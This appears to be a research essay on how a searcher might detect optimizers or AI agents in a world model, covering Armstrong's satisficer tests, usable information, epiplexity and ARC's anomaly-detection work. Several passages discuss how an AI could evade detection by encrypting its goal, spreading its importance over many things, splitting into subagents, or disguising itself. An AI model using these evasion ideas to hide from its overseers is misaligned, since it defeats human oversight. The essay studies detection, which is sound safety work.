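Some optimizers are supposed to score low. *Detecting agents and subagents* states that a good satisficer should never register as a powerful agent, and suggests that this could even define a satisficer. The term usually means an agent that stops once its result is good enough, but in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong uses it for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world.

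He asks how such an agent would look to maximisers with other goals. For many of them, learning whether the satisficer exists should reveal little about the future and hardly affect how well they expect to do. They should also gain little from replacing its goal with theirs or trading with it. A satisficer in this sense has low knowledge and intervention scores by definition.

The searcher then can't tell from a low score whether an optimizer is harmless or dormant. Under the usual definition, it could be both. An agent that wants ten paperclips does almost nothing after making the tenth, but one commenter pointed out that it would use all its resources against an opponent who made that target hard to reach. Another observed that "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" both satisfy the agent, so it might choose whichever plan it thought of first. A third suggested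 that a well-behaved satisficer should consider plans in order of effort and side effects, so that it would adjust the curtains long before it thought of launching a satellite to block the sun.

Armstrong's further conditions are more useful here. A satisficer should not effectively resist an agent that wants the exact opposite, or effectively help a maximiser that shares its goal. He also suggests giving it hypothetical destructive powers that it could use without giving anything up, and seeing whether it uses them. These are in effect tests for dormancy, since they involve changing the agent's circumstances and observing what it does. They suit someone who has built an AI and knows its goal, but a searcher with an unlabelled slice doesn't know whose goal to oppose.

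### Information that the observer can't use

A searcher could also have complete information about an optimizer but be unable to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else.

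Xu and colleagues therefore build the observer's limits into the measure. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to her, where a method f turns what she sees, x, into probabilities for what she wants to know, y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss she can achieve without seeing X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, decrypting a message increases the usable information, whereas no amount of processing can increase mutual information. Usable information also has a direction. It is easy to multiply two large primes and very hard to recover them from their product, so the primes are informative about the product but the product is almost useless for predicting the primes.

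This matters even without a code. An observer who can only add up evidence from separate parts gets 0 usable bits from the two halves of a split goal, even if she sees both. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about learning systems, whose internal states can hold a lot of information in a form that a simpler model can't use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version of usable information that scores single cases. This suits rare optimizers better than an average does, though a single case can score below zero if the observer would have done better ignoring what she saw.

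Optimizers that look like noise are even harder to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small random seed into a long string that looks random. If it turns 128 bits into a million, the entropy of the string is at most 128 bits. But in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove that for observers with realistic limits on computation, the output of a strong generator has nearly as much entropy as truly random bits. It also has almost no epiplexity, their measure of how much structure such an observer can learn from data. Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives the observer the shortest total description of the data.

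They tried this by training language models to predict what a row of 64 cells, updated by a simple rule, would look like 48 steps later. The models quickly learned to predict one rule, which produces periodic patterns. Under another, called rule 30, the results stayed as unpredictable as noise and the models learned no structure. Under a third, rule 54, the models improved slowly and learned a lot. The three rules are about equally simple, so an observer can't tell from how random a region looks whether something simple is producing it.

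Suppose the toy controller stores its goal in a code that nobody can break in practice. The coded text still determines the goal, so its knowledge score is 2 bits, but its usable score is about 0. The intervention test works better here, because the searcher can overwrite the coded text and watch the valley change without understanding either. The controller also has to decode its goal to act on it, so the means of decoding must be somewhere in the slice, though the searcher might not recognise them.

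This makes it hard to choose how clever the evaluator should be. Armstrong needed a coarse evaluator that couldn't trace a storm back to a single air molecule. An evaluator that coarse will also overlook many optimizers whose workings are hard to understand. A cleverer one would understand more of them, but might again find molecules worth changing.

### Spreading importance over many places

Armstrong considers an AI that knows about the definition and tries to defeat it by making its own behaviour depend on an enormous number of unrelated things. All of them would then be important, and the AI would be only one important thing among very many. He replies that they are important only because of the AI, so their importance disappears in a hypothetical world where the AI has been removed.

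The reply is a good one for an AI's designers, although it sounds circular because the searcher has to know what to remove. Armstrong was discussing an AI under a restriction based on the definition. The designers of such an AI know where it is, so they can compare the world in which it starts with the world in which it doesn't. *Agents detecting agents* makes this explicit in its first assumption, that one can define the AI and the event that turns it on.

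A searcher can also use it, with more work. Suppose the controller picks one of two patterns according to whether the number of "on" cells among 1,000 scattered cells is odd or even. Changing any one cell changes the pattern, so each cell's one-change score is as high as the controller's. The searcher now removes each region in turn and checks how much everything else still matters. Removing one cell leaves the other 999 as important as before, but after she removes the controller, none of the 1,000 matters any more. This test shows her where the controller is, so the reply doesn't depend on her already knowing.

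The test assumes that the controller is one of the regions she tries. If the controller has a spare that takes over, removing either one alone leaves all thousand cells important, and she has to test combinations again. Some things that aren't optimizers also pass the test, such as the controller's battery. A lottery machine passes too, because the position of every ball matters while the machine is there and none of them matters without it. For this problem, the random-setting score is simpler, because it gives each scattered cell 0 from the start, as it did for each of the volcano's gas bubbles.

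An AI might instead divide itself into many independent subagents. Armstrong would look for strong importance in one place that later becomes dispersed, which requires a series of slices but not the AI's location. He thinks an AI with a large impact is at a natural disadvantage, because the moment when someone creates it or it escapes is so informative. This is convincing for an AI that starts in one building, but less so for one that emerges gradually from thousands of connected systems, where there may be no such moment. Armstrong judged that the definition seemed "underspecified rather than easily hackable", which is fair, although some ways of specifying it would make it easier to hack.

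### Predictors that contain agents

All the scores depend on predicting the future. Nobody can simulate a city atom by atom, so a predictor has to take shortcuts, and the best ones may already model parts of the city as agents.

Finzi and colleagues describe how this happens in the Game of Life. An observer with enough computing power needs to know only the rule, and can predict the grid by applying it repeatedly. An observer with less has to learn what kinds of objects exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Her program is longer but takes less time to run. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they found evidence of the effect in rule 54, which also produces gliders. A model that could work through the intermediate steps could use the short rule, while one that had to predict the final row directly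 had to learn the patterns.

By the same reasoning, a practical predictor of traffic probably has to represent drivers, including where they want to go. Armstrong's evaluator therefore can't rank a rival as important unless its predictor represents the rival reasonably well. If the predictor treats a data centre as just a warm building, the evaluator will give the AI inside the same score as a warm building. Finding an optimizer this way therefore depends on someone having already identified it, in some form, in the model.

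This isn't necessarily circular, because a model can represent something that its users don't know how to find in it. A chess program represents many weaknesses in its opponent's position that its programmers couldn't point to in the code. But part of the problem is now to locate the optimizer's representation in the predictor, rather than the optimizer itself in the physics. If a very detailed predictor simulates a capable agent closely enough, the simulated agent may also work out that someone is using the simulation to look for it, and change its behavior in response. A predictor that represents agents only in outline avoids most of this difficulty, but misses whatever the outline leaves out.

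### Finding gliders by explaining correlations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a way to find things inside a predictor without defining them first. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who see the grid only through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what one looks like.

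The scientists train a model to predict the sensors and then look for the reason the model reproduces the correlation. Suppose the model fills a grid at random and runs the rule. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no correlation. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, and that a glider with nothing in its way crosses A and, 100 steps later, B. ARC's rough version of this argument predicts a rate of 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors and within a factor of three of the real one. To find out whether a glider caused a new pair of signals, the scientists check whether the steps in the argument happened, that is, whether the five cells appeared and nothing blocked the glider.

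For finding optimizers, this method has a clear advantage over scoring regions. The scientists start from a coincidence that needs explaining, and they don't have to choose a region's size or decide what should replace it. Armstrong's example of half the sky turning into space colonisation equipment is a much larger coincidence of this kind. But the method finds causes in general, so it can also lead to something that isn't an optimizer, such as a volcano that buries twenty villages in ash on the same afternoon.

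It also depends on having seen the usual case many times, which seriously limits its use for unexpected optimizers. ARC's approach to unusual cases is to look for any argument that explains nearly all of the original correlation, say 99.9%, but doesn't apply to the new example. If there is one, the new example may not be a glider. This would catch a machine that imitates a glider to fool the scientists, so it could help with disguised optimizers, whose surroundings look normal for an abnormal reason. It would also reject some real gliders. A "glider gun", a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, makes them in a way the usual argument doesn't cover. ARC would like to fix this by pointing to the latest common cause of the two signals, which is the glider itself and not whatever made it, but isn't sure this will work.

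Splitting the usual argument is an even easier way to reject a real glider. Every new example has some feature that was rare before, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells. One can divide the argument into a part for examples with that feature and a part for those without it, keep only the second part, and conclude that the new example is anomalous. ARC hopes to rule out such splits on the grounds that the argument does not depend on the feature.

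The approach also requires that an observer can tell different causes apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the worry with Fermat's test for prime numbers, which checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knew only this test would see the same result from two quite different causes. Better tests exist for primes, and ARC had no clear example of different causes that nobody knows how to separate efficiently. It still put only about a 20% chance on a sufficiently general rule that different causes can be told apart efficiently. If the rule fails, an optimizer could be disguised so well that even a predictor that correctly forecasts its effects provides no practical way to recognise it.

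So far there is little evidence that the method works in practice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that look for unusual causes behind a language model's output. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every surprising result of a computation very likely has an explanation. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself.

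ARC now concentrates on finding the explanations, and expects that this will require watching a system during training. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it does. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Armstrong's suggestion to follow importance forward from before an AI's creation has a similar advantage, because the builders' plans may be readable even if the finished machine isn't. Someone with only a single later slice would first have to reconstruct the earlier ones. The laws of physics may allow this in principle, but it would take far more computing power than anyone has.
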